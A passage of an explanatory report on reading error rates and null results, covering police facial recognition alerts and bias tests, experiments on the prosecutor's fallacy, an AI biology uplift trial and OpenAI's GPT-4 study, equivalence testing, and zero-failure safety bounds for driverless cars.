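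The base rate, here the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, can explain the contrast. The Met had one correct alert for roughly every 1,520 faces. At the same frequency, BTP would have had about 217 correct alerts, and its single error would have been less than half a per cent of its alerts. The table shows the same system in different crowds, assuming that it recognises 80% of the people on the list and raises one false alert per 300,000 faces.

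| Share of passers-by on the watchlist | Correct alerts per 3 million faces | False alerts per 3 million faces | False share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,200 | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 24 | 10 | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 10 | 81% |

The first row resembles the Met's year, and the last is closer to the railway pilot. A Met pilot in Croydon, south London, is a useful comparison with BTP's, although it scanned about 40% more people. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* reports that more than 470,000 people walked past cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures from October 2025 to March 2026, with one false alert. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* counts more than 170 arrests. If each arrest followed its own alert, fewer than 0.6% of the Croydon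 alerts were false.

The British Transport Police's watchlist may partly explain the low base rate. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, the force uses only its own custody images, so many people wanted by other forces would not be on the list. The lack of correct alerts could also mean that the system failed to recognise wanted people, and the published counts are not enough to rule this out.

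The close agreement between the two forces' rates per face is partly luck. BTP's rate is based on only one false alert, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 13 million to 1 in 59,000, which is too wide to establish that its cameras were as accurate as the Met's. The pilot does show that a system can have a tiny error rate per face and still produce no correct alerts.

An alert still carries information when most alerts are false. Under the table's assumptions, a person on the watchlist is 240,000 times as likely to trigger an alert as someone who is not. Even if only one passer-by in a million is on the list, an alert raises the probability that the person flagged is on it to about one in five, which can justify a second look at the photograph.

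### Experiments on false positives and matching evidence

The best-known experiments on these mistakes come from medicine and law. In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 20 medical students, 20 junior doctors and 20 senior doctors at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false positive rate of 5%. The participants had to give the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease, knowing nothing else about the person.

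If the test detects every case, testing 1,000 people produces one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the correct answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 participants gave that answer. The most common answer was 95%, from 27 people, and the average was 56%.

Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues repeated the question at a Boston hospital and published the results in 2014 as *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*. Of their 61 participants, mostly qualified doctors, 14 answered correctly and 27 again said 95%. The median answer was 66%, 33 times the correct answer.

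Some of these doctors may have misunderstood the term "false positive rate" rather than ignored the base rate. A false positive rate of 5% conventionally means that 5% of healthy people test positive. Someone who thinks it means that 5% of positive results are false will answer 95%, which is correct under that definition. "False alert rate" can cause the same confusion because it sounds like the share of alerts that are false.

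In a criminal trial, the inversion error is called the prosecutor's fallacy. It mistakes the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence for the chance that a person who matches is innocent. The psychologists William Thompson and Edward Schumann tested it in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (1987). In their first experiment, 144 undergraduates read about a robbery in which the suspect's hair matched the robber's. They estimated the probability of guilt before and after learning how common such hair was.

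One group read that there was only a 2% chance of a match if the suspect were innocent. The other read that 2% of people had such hair, and was told how many people in the city that would be. About 22% of the first group committed the prosecutor's fallacy by putting the probability of guilt at 98%, compared with 4% of the second. But the second wording led more people to make the opposite mistake, with about 17% giving the match no weight, compared with 8% of the first group. Thompson and Schumann called this the defence attorney's fallacy, in which people dismiss a match because many others would match too.

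In a second experiment, 73 students read both fallacious arguments about a matching blood type. About 29% accepted the prosecutor's argument and 69% accepted the defence's. People can therefore err in either direction, depending on the wording and who argues the case.

Someone who applied the prosecutor's fallacy to the Met's figures would conclude that a flagged person had a 1 in 315,000 chance of being innocent, when the recorded share of false alerts was 1 in 208. The same reasoning would have failed completely in the railway pilot. These experiments make it plausible that police officers would make this error, but the participants were doctors and students answering written questions, with no photograph to check or person to talk to.

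### Eight of the ten people were black

Eight of the ten people the Met's system falsely flagged were black. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* quotes the force's report as saying that this came from "a very small sample size" and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant". The quoted statement doesn't name a test or give the share of black people in the crowd, and the result of any such test depends heavily on that share.

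A simple binomial test treats the ten false alerts as ten independent draws from the crowd. The table gives the probability that at least eight would involve black people if ethnicity made no difference to the risk of a false alert. For comparison, about 13.5% of London's residents were black in the 2021 census. Lewisham had the highest share of any borough, at about 27%.

| Black share of the crowd | Probability of at least eight in ten |
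|---|---|
| 13.5% | 0.0004% |
| 27% | 0.07% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 17% |

By the usual 5% standard, the imbalance is statistically significant unless black people made up about half of the crowd. A two-sided test, which also allows for imbalances in the other direction, lowers that share to about 44%. The Met attributes the imbalance to where it deployed the cameras, according to South West Londoner. Location surely matters, and the people on a high street may differ from the borough's residents, but half is well above the black share of any borough's population.

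The Met may have used another baseline, such as the ethnic mix of all its alerts. A watchlist with many black faces will also produce more false alerts for black passers-by if people tend to resemble others of the same ethnicity, even when the software treats every comparison alike. The binomial test cannot separate this cause from a fault in the software.

If a quarter of the crowd was black, a black passer-by was 12 times as likely as anyone else to trigger a false alert, but the chance was still only about 1 in 98,000. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, and they spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

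Because the sample is small, a test may not detect bias, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that there is none. Earlier results also gave reason to expect an imbalance. In Mansfield's test at a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 people falsely matched were black, although black volunteers made 29% of the passes. This difference was statistically significant.

At a threshold of 0.60, with the adjusted settings, the system falsely matched seven people: four Asian, three black and none white. Mansfield found no significant imbalance, which his criteria counted as "equitable". But white volunteers made 45% of the passes, so if ethnicity made no difference, the chance that none of the seven would be white was about 1.5%. All seven were also aged 21 to 30, a group that made 26% of the passes. If age made no difference, the chance of that was below 1 in 10,000. Both calculations somewhat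 exaggerate the evidence because the patterns were chosen after seeing the results, but they show how much the conclusion can depend on the choice of test.

Mansfield's report also comes close to the inversion error when it describes statistical significance as measuring whether a difference "is likely due to chance", which no p-value can show. It then correctly links the 5% level to the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis.

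The Met now normally uses a threshold of 0.64, at which the test produced no false matches. Pete Fussey, a professor who had led the Essex review, told The Guardian that seven false matches at 0.60 were too few to support the Met's claims, and that the study had not really assessed false matches at 0.64. Chiswick replied that at 0.64 "there is no statistically significant bias". The test could not have found bias at that threshold, because there were no false matches to compare. The higher threshold makes false alerts rarer for people of every ethnicity, but the test cannot show whether the remaining ones are spread evenly across ethnic groups. Two months later, in the release that announced the ten false alerts, Chiswick said the force wanted to demonstrate that it used the technology "fairly and without bias".

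### Matches in court and in investigations

In February 2024, the Met's cameras flagged Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, near London Bridge after the system matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. According to South West Londoner, they held him for 30 minutes although he showed them several identity documents. Nobody recorded how likely the officers thought the match was to be correct, so the case does not prove that they misread an error rate.

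A false alert rate averaged over the whole crowd is a poor measure of the risk to people in Thompson's position. Mansfield's volunteers included a pair of identical twins, whose photographs scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, well above the Met's threshold. An identical twin of someone on the watchlist could therefore expect to trigger alerts regularly. The photographs of a pair of fraternal twins scored no higher against each other than those of unrelated people.

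Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in the High Court, which dismissed their claim in April 2026. According to the summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the issue was whether the policy left officers too much discretion over where and against whom they used the cameras. The judges stressed that they were not considering the technology's merits as a policing tool. They refused to admit expert reports on its reach or effectiveness, and noted that the claimants had not developed concerns about discrimination into a separate challenge.

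In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said the judgment showed that "fairness, accuracy and accountability were part of the design". The court had found the policy lawful, which does not establish that the system is accurate. Rowley's evidence for accuracy was that three million faces had produced 12 false alerts in the previous year. Those counts are easier to understand than a percentage, but readers would also need the total number of alerts to work out how often an alert was wrong.

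Rowley also said trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. The British Transport Police's equality assessment, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), likewise says the technology "does not qualify as formal identification". These rules guard against the prosecutor's fallacy if officers follow them.

Inspectors found that some investigators did not follow similar rules for retrospective facial recognition, in which police search a database for a face from an existing image. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the November report by His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence they had to check, not evidence. Some made too few enquiries before acting, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the results. The findings concern what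 officers believed about matches, not how they read a published error rate, and do not cover live cameras.

Overconfidence is especially risky in these searches because the software, in the version that Mansfield tested, has no threshold and always returns a list of the closest faces. When the right person was in the database, that person came first in every search, a success rate of 100%. When the person is not in the database, the search still returns a list, and the first face on it is always the wrong person. An investigator who overlooks this could easily conclude from the 100% rate that the first face is always the right person.

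The government had already acknowledged bias in one algorithm used for retrospective searches. Its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* says the police were "confident" that training and operational practices protected the public from that bias. The government had still asked the inspectorate to check, and the inspectors found that those practices sometimes failed.

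## A laboratory trial that found no significant effect of AI help

The Metropolitan Police took comfort from an imbalance that was "not statistically significant", although its test had only ten false alerts. Readers might be tempted to take similar comfort from a trial published in February 2026, which tested whether AI chatbots could help an untrained person make a virus. Biosecurity researchers call such help uplift.

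*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs), with misuse filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on low-risk tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was completing all three core tasks. The people who judged success did not know who had used AI.

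Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%).

### What nine successes can show

If AI made no difference, each of the nine successful people was about equally likely to be in either group, and at least four of them would be in the AI group about 76% of the time. Hong and colleagues report this as a p-value of 0.759. The surveys of researchers suggest that many readers would mistake it for the probability that AI makes no difference.

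The same coin tosses show how lopsided the result had to be to count as significant. With nine successes in all, a split of seven to two in favour of AI gives a p-value of about 0.087, which is above the usual 5% cut-off. Only a split of eight to one or nine to nil would have given a p-value below it.

The ratio of the two success rates, called the risk ratio, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are reasonably compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. "No significant difference" means only that this interval includes 1, the ratio that corresponds to no effect.

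Statistical power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Suppose AI truly doubles the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The power of this trial to detect the doubling can be worked out in three steps:

1. On average, five people in the internet group and ten in the AI group would succeed.
2. Against five successes in the internet group, the AI group needs at least 13 for a significant result on Fisher's exact test, which the team used.
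3. With a true rate of 13.2%, 77 people produce 13 or more successes only about 21% of the time. Averaging over the other numbers of successes that the internet group might have had raises the power to about 29%.

A less cautious test, which the team had planned to use before it saw how few people succeeded, has a power of about 39%. Hong and colleagues put the power at 36% for a doubling of the odds, which is a slightly smaller effect. By any of these figures, a trial of this size has only about one chance in three of detecting a doubling.

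The team expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. About 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting that gap, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than the pilot tests and the experts had suggested.

The result still counts as evidence. A split of four to five is about 2.5 times as probable if AI makes no difference as if AI doubles the success rate, and about 6.5 times as probable as if AI triples it. Someone who considered only "no difference" and "doubling", and began by thinking them equally likely, should move from 50% to about 71% confidence in "no difference", which leaves a probability of about 29% for doubling.

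### The pooled estimate

Because so few people completed the whole core sequence, Hong and colleagues later fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks in the trial, including two outside that sequence. The AI group had done better on four of the five, and far more people had succeeded at some individual tasks than at the whole sequence. The model uses these task results and allows for differences in skill between participants.

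| Estimate | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Probability that AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, counts alone | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 (confidence) | Not defined |
| Core sequence, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 (credible) | 77.8% |
| A "typical" similar task, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 (credible) | 85.5% |

The figure 2.62 appears in both the first and last rows by coincidence, since those rows report different quantities. The first two rows report the same outcome, but one estimate suggests that AI slightly hindered people and the other that it probably helped them. An official who saw only "5.2% versus 6.6%" could easily miss that the estimates disagree.

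The probabilities in the last column are what a decision-maker wants, but they depend on the model and its priors, and the team chose this analysis after seeing the data. Participants also chose which tasks to attempt, and some tasks were open only to people who had passed an earlier one, which makes the single-task results harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues overstate the result slightly when they say the upper limit excludes effects above 2.6-fold, because a 95% credible interval usually leaves a probability of about 2.5% above its upper end.

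The results for one core task show how arbitrary the 5% significance cut-off can be. In the full sample, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at the task, a risk ratio of 1.25 (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the risk ratio was 1.28 (p = 0.025). The estimated benefit is almost the same in both analyses, but only the second is statistically significant.

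### Equivalence testing

An ordinary significance test puts the burden of proof on anyone who suspects a danger, because it starts by assuming no difference, and a small or noisy study will usually fail to reject that assumption.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the person who claims that an effect is negligible. The researchers first choose a margin, which is the smallest effect that would matter. They then assume that the true effect is at least that large, and drop this assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. They can do this by computing a 90% confidence interval and checking whether it lies wholly inside the margin. Drug regulators use this method to decide whether a generic medicine delivers the same dose to the blood as the original. For a safety claim, only the upper end of the interval matters, because the concern is that AI might make novices better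 at producing viruses.

Hong and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, but their counts allow an approximate one. The upper limit of the 90% interval is about 2.2 for the risk ratio and about 5.4 percentage points for the difference between the groups.

| Effect of AI on the success rate | Can the trial rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Adds 15 percentage points | Yes |
| Adds 5 percentage points | No |
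| Triples it | Yes |
| Doubles it | No, but only narrowly |
| Raises it by half | No |

A trial with success rates this low would need roughly 365 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, almost five times as many as Active Site had. That figure assumes AI makes no difference, and if AI helps a little, the trial would have to be larger.

A government cannot derive the margin from statistics alone. One that considers a 50% increase in the number of capable novices intolerable needs a much stricter test than one that worries only about a tripling. It also has to choose the margin before the results arrive, because anyone who has seen the interval can pick a margin just outside it.

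### How people read the result

Hong and colleagues mostly describe their trial well. They call it "underpowered" and give the power calculation, but their wording is looser elsewhere. They conclude in the abstract that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures", and they say in the discussion that access to the models "did not improve completion" of the core tasks. Both statements are true of the 153 people in the trial, but a reader could take them as findings about novices in general. The researchers do add, immediately after the statement in the discussion, that the low success rates limit what anyone can learn from the trial.

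Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, is more careful than the paper. It warns that one or two lucky participants could swing the result and says that a precise estimate would need a larger sample. It claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect," which is very close to what an equivalence test would support.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives a rare record of how a null result changed people's estimates of a risk. The researchers surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Before seeing the result, the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, at 30% and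 40%.

The forecasters clearly overestimated how often novices would succeed. If the AI group's true success rate had been the predicted 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The trial is much weaker evidence that they overestimated how much AI multiplies a novice's chances, because the predicted rise from 12% to 27% is a 2.25-fold increase, which is inside the trial's 95% confidence interval.

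After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters again estimated the probability that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This seems a sensible response to evidence of this strength. A forecaster who took "no significant difference" as proof that AI adds nothing would have had reason to cut the risk from AI help to novices almost to zero, though the survey did not ask about that risk separately.

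The forecasters seem to have been less cautious in predicting the results of a repeat trial. The median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 with newer models, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 6% to 7.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate in 2025 was much wider, from about 2% to 13%, even without allowing for better models. The narrow range of answers shows that the forecasters had similar best guesses, which doesn't mean they were certain of them, but they may have relied too heavily on the observed rates of 5% and 7%.

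Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, argues that the result rightly lowered estimates of the risk, because most experts had expected AI to help novices more than the team observed. In a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Righetti points out that AI models had begun to beat experts on written biology tests, but nobody knew how far this would carry over to a novice in a laboratory. The trial also settled an older disagreement about how well novices do without AI, which will make a later trial easier to interpret.

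This argument is sound because it does not depend on AI having had no effect. A result can be good evidence against a large effect, which many of the experts had predicted, even if it is poor evidence about a small one. Righetti also warns that trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, where people have longer to learn how to use it. He says that a trial should never be the only basis for judging risk.

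Press coverage was uneven. The Economist's *Bio hazards* (2026) reported that AI models "provided no significant uplift", which many readers will take to mean "no important uplift". But the article also gave the counts, four people against five, and included Righetti's warning not to dismiss the fact that some novices succeeded. An editorial in the same magazine, *From cyber-security to biosecurity*, went further, saying that today's public models appear to give novices "little practical help at the laboratory bench". "Appear" is a fair hedge, but the trial could not distinguish little help from a doubling, and it tested models from mid-2025 rather than those available when the editorial was published.

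Even specialists sometimes wrote as though the trial had proved there was no uplift. In November 2026 researchers at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND published a reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It sets out two rival explanations of the result. One is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that no text can teach, and the other is that the models of 2025 gave poor advice. Both explanations, like the title, assume that the models failed to help, which the trial did not show.

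The reanalysis still helps in judging how long the result will stay relevant. It examines one task, which began with a planning step people could do at a desk. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group got this step right but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested a lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks and found that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate at the bench to as much as 41%. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants. A government that treated the 2025 result as a lasting limit on what AI can do for novices would be relying on faults that developers have since partly fixed.

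### Experiments on trained readers

The tendency to read "not significant" as "no effect" is well established outside AI. In *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, McShane and Gal (2016) showed researchers a summary of an invented cancer trial in which patients lived an average of 8.2 months on one treatment and 7.5 on the other. Some respondents were given a p-value of 0.01 and others 0.27. McShane and Gal then asked which group had lived longer, referring only to the patients in the trial.

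The p-value has no bearing on that question, because 8.2 is larger than 7.5 either way. Yet respondents who saw the larger p-value were much more likely to answer that there was no difference. The respondents included people who had published in a leading medical journal. In a 2017 follow-up, McShane and Gal found the same tendency among statisticians. The tendency was weaker, but still present, when they asked people to choose a treatment instead of describing the evidence. That is mildly encouraging for officials, who have to make choices, but they usually depend on experts to describe the evidence first.

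Published papers contain the same mistake. *Scientists rise up against statistical significance* (Amrhein, Greenland and McShane, 2019) reports an analysis of 791 articles in five journals, about half of which wrongly treated a non-significant result as showing no effect. It also describes two studies of whether certain anti-inflammatory drugs are linked to a heart rhythm disorder. Both estimated a 20% increase in risk, but the earlier study was more precise and its result was significant. The later study had a 95% confidence interval from a 3% decrease to a 48% increase. Its researchers concluded that there was no association and that their findings contradicted the earlier ones, even though the two estimates were the same.

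### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

A dispute from 2024 shows how the choice of test can make a reassuring result more likely. That January, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study of its GPT-4 model in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions about biological threats. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten among the experts and 0.25 among the students. It raised average completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively.

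OpenAI made many comparisons, and each one added another chance of a false alarm, just as each resubmission to an audit adds another chance of a wrongful pass. The company therefore applied a correction that raised the standard of evidence for each comparison. After the correction, none of the gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

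The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the correction was too strict, and that a less conservative analysis would have found a significant gain. The disagreement is about whether a false positive is worse than a missed effect. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% cut-off by the number of comparisons, so ten comparisons lower it to 0.5%. An effect that a single test would detect half of the time then has only about a one in five chance of being detected.

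The correction works well when researchers hope to announce a discovery, because it stops them from picking out a lucky result, but it works poorly when a company hopes to show that its product is safe, because each extra comparison makes it easier to find no significant effect. Marcus was right about that, although dropping the correction entirely would have made false positives more common. A claim of "at most" also needs a different kind of support, because it concerns the largest plausible effect, which depends on the upper end of a confidence interval. With about 25 people in each arm, those intervals were bound to be wide.

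### Acting on a risk that tests cannot rule out

In May 2025, a month before the Active Site trial began, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards against helping people make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The company said it had not established that the model was capable enough to require these safeguards under its safety policy. It applied them because, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out. According to *Bio hazards*, OpenAI and Google also strengthened their precautions that year.

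Like an equivalence test, Anthropic's rule places the burden of proof on showing that any effect is small. The nine successes in the Active Site trial would have justified doing nothing under a rule to add safeguards only if a trial finds a significant effect, but would have justified adding them under a rule to do so unless a trial rules out a doubling.

The two rules also give developers different incentives. A company that needs safeguards only after a significant result can avoid them by running a small trial. With 20 people in each group and the success rates seen here, the chance of detecting a doubling would be about 4%. If the company must instead rule out a doubling, it has a reason to pay for a large trial, because a small one would be useless to it. Righetti puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and says most of the cost of such trials is fixed.

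No trial can show that an effect is exactly zero, so a rule that requires safeguards whenever a developer "cannot rule out" an effect, without specifying its size, would keep every safeguard in place forever. Safeguards also have drawbacks, such as refusals to answer legitimate scientific questions. A workable rule has to state how large an effect the developer must rule out, and with what confidence.

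It can also depend on whether the developer can reverse its decision. Righetti argues that a company may release a model before a full trial is complete if it can tighten the safeguards later and the chance of misuse in the meantime is low. This reasoning does not apply to a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are free to download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

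## Driverless cars and records without a failure

Safety tests often end with no failures. Such a record can rule out only failure rates above a certain level, which depends on how long the test lasted. Driverless cars are the best-studied example, because road deaths are so rare that even a dangerous car can drive millions of miles without one.

### The bound for a clean record

Suppose a car has a constant average death rate per mile, and one mile has no effect on the next. The probability that it drives a given distance without a death is then exp(−rate × miles), where exp is the exponential function. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance:

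exp(−rate × miles) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives rate × miles = 2.996, so the distance needed to rule out a given rate is about 3 divided by that rate.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the death rate of human drivers in the United States, 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, as a benchmark for driverless cars. They calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them. Waymo (2026), which runs robotaxis in several American cities, now reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million miles in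 about 16 months.

That distance is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. One death raises it to about 435 million miles. If the cars' death rate were close to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. At Waymo's pace, that is about 42 years of driving.

The same formula gives the "rule of three" for AI tests. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A chatbot that refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test could still comply with about 1% of such requests. At that rate, a million harmful requests would lead to about 10,000 failures. The developer would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

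Rates this small are easy to misstate by a large factor. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the 95% upper bound for 7.14 million miles without a death as roughly 0.42 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by 7.14 million gives 42 per 100 million, a hundred times as many. If the published figure were correct, those miles would already have shown the cars to be safer than human drivers, yet the paper states in the same sentence that proof would take hundreds of millions more miles.

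### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% chance of being safer

A car that is as dangerous as human drivers has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A regulator who sees such a record might misread this as a 95% chance that the car is safer than a human driver. Kalra and Paddock distinguish between these two probabilities, but only in a footnote.

To get a probability, the regulator needs a prior and an alternative. Suppose the car either has the human death rate or one-fifth of it. The chance of a clean record is 5% in the first case and exp(−0.6), or about 55%, in the second. The record is therefore 11 times as probable at the lower death rate.

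| Probability that the car is as dangerous as human drivers, before the test | After 275 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 45% |

A regulator who began with strong doubts should still think it nearly an even bet that the car is no safer than a human.

How much a clean record shows also depends on the alternative being considered. If the only other possibility were a car with 80% of the human death rate, a clean record would be less than twice as probable for the safer car. Someone who initially gave each possibility a 50% probability should still give the less safe one about 35%. A clean record of this length is therefore strong evidence that a car is excellent rather than average, but weak evidence that it is slightly better than average.

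### Conservative Bayesian inference

Real assessors have to consider every possible death rate, not just two. In a full Bayesian calculation, they spread their prior belief over all of these rates. When the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of that spread that nobody can justify.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, propose a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only three inputs from the assessor instead of a full prior. The assessor states a safety goal, the probability that the car already meets it, and a floor below which no car's death rate could fall, for example because tyres sometimes burst. Many priors fit these statements, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior probability that the car is safe enough.

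For a record without deaths, the worst case has a simple form. The belief that the car meets its goal sits exactly at the goal, the highest death rate that still counts as success. The remaining belief sits just above the limit the assessor wants to rule out. If it sat at a much higher rate, a clean record would quickly disprove it, so placing it there would make the car look better. With a prior probability θ that the death rate is at or below the goal g, the probability that it is below the limit p after n clean miles is at least

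θ exp(−gn) ÷ [θ exp(−gn) + (1 − θ) exp(−pn)]

Zhao and colleagues take the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the limit and one hundredth of that rate as the goal. The table shows how far driverless cars must travel without a death for the posterior probability that their rate is within the limit to reach 95%. The middle row applies their formula to a prior probability of 50%.

| Prior probability that the car meets the goal | Miles needed without a death |
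|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

An assessor who starts at 90% only has to move from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 19 to 1, which takes a quarter of RAND's distance. The even prior happens to need almost exactly RAND's distance, but Zhao and colleagues stress that the two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings", since only theirs is a probability about the car.

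The saving is justified only if the 90% is, and that requires near-certainty, before any road test, that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simulations, or from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop and that engineers can check by conventional methods. A sceptic could reasonably reject this for a car that depends on machine learning. The method also never supports a claim stricter than the goal, however far the car drives.

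Conservative Bayesian inference becomes very demanding once deaths occur. To show a death rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, the RAND approach needs about 5 billion miles, while conservative Bayesian inference with the 90% prior needs about 79 billion. Under the worst-case prior after deaths have occurred, a car that meets its goal would have an extremely low death rate, so each death is strong evidence that the car has not met it.

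### Easy miles and hard miles

Both methods treat every mile as equally risky. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, but only a tenth of them on difficult roads. Those 27.5 million miles can only rule out a death rate above about 11 per 100 million miles on such roads. If difficult roads later make up half of the fleet's driving, its overall death rate could still be more than 5 per 100 million miles, five times the human average.

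Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that pooling data from different driving conditions can make predictions too optimistic, including those from conservative Bayesian inference. In his invented example, accident rates differ across five kinds of driving conditions, and an assessor starts out 82% sure that the overall rate is below 3 accidents per 1,000 miles. After five cars drive 500 miles without an accident, conservative Bayesian inference raises the assessor's confidence to 93%, but a model that keeps the five conditions separate lowers it to 76%.

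Confidence falls despite the record without a failure because the cars drove a quarter of their miles in the most dangerous condition, which the assessor had expected to make up only a tenth. In Popov's model, this raises the expected share of future driving in that condition, and 127 miles there without a failure are too few to outweigh the change.

The example shows that a method with a conservative prior can still be optimistic about road conditions. It doesn't show how large the error would be for real cars, because Popov chose the accident rates for illustration. He also acknowledges that his model makes the strong assumption that driving in one condition reveals nothing about safety in another. If testers sought out hard roads, their mileage would also be a poor guide to the mix of roads in later use. But his advice to record the conditions in which a car drove its miles doesn't depend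 on the model.

### What Waymo's record shows about injuries

Waymo publishes the largest record of driving without a human at the wheel, covering 271.3 million miles through June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. This implies three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The count includes every such crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of who was hurt or at fault.

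Three crashes is a small number, but the expected number is large enough for the comparison to be informative. Assuming the human rate is known exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. The next table repeats the calculation for each city, using Waymo's mileage and Waymo's estimates of the human rate. The last column gives the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. For zero crashes, this is about 3.7 crashes rather than 3, because the interval leaves 2.5% at each end.

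| Area | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Highest Waymo rate in the interval, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 32.6 | 2 | 22% |
| Los Angeles | 10.1 | 0 | 37% |
| Phoenix | 9.5 | 1 | 59% |
| Austin | 3.6 | 0 | 103% |
| Atlanta | 1.9 | 0 | about 195% |
| All five | 58 | 3 | 15% |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The Los Angeles record is strong evidence of a lower crash rate, but the Atlanta record is much weaker, because drivers of average human risk would have had no serious crashes there about 15% of the time.

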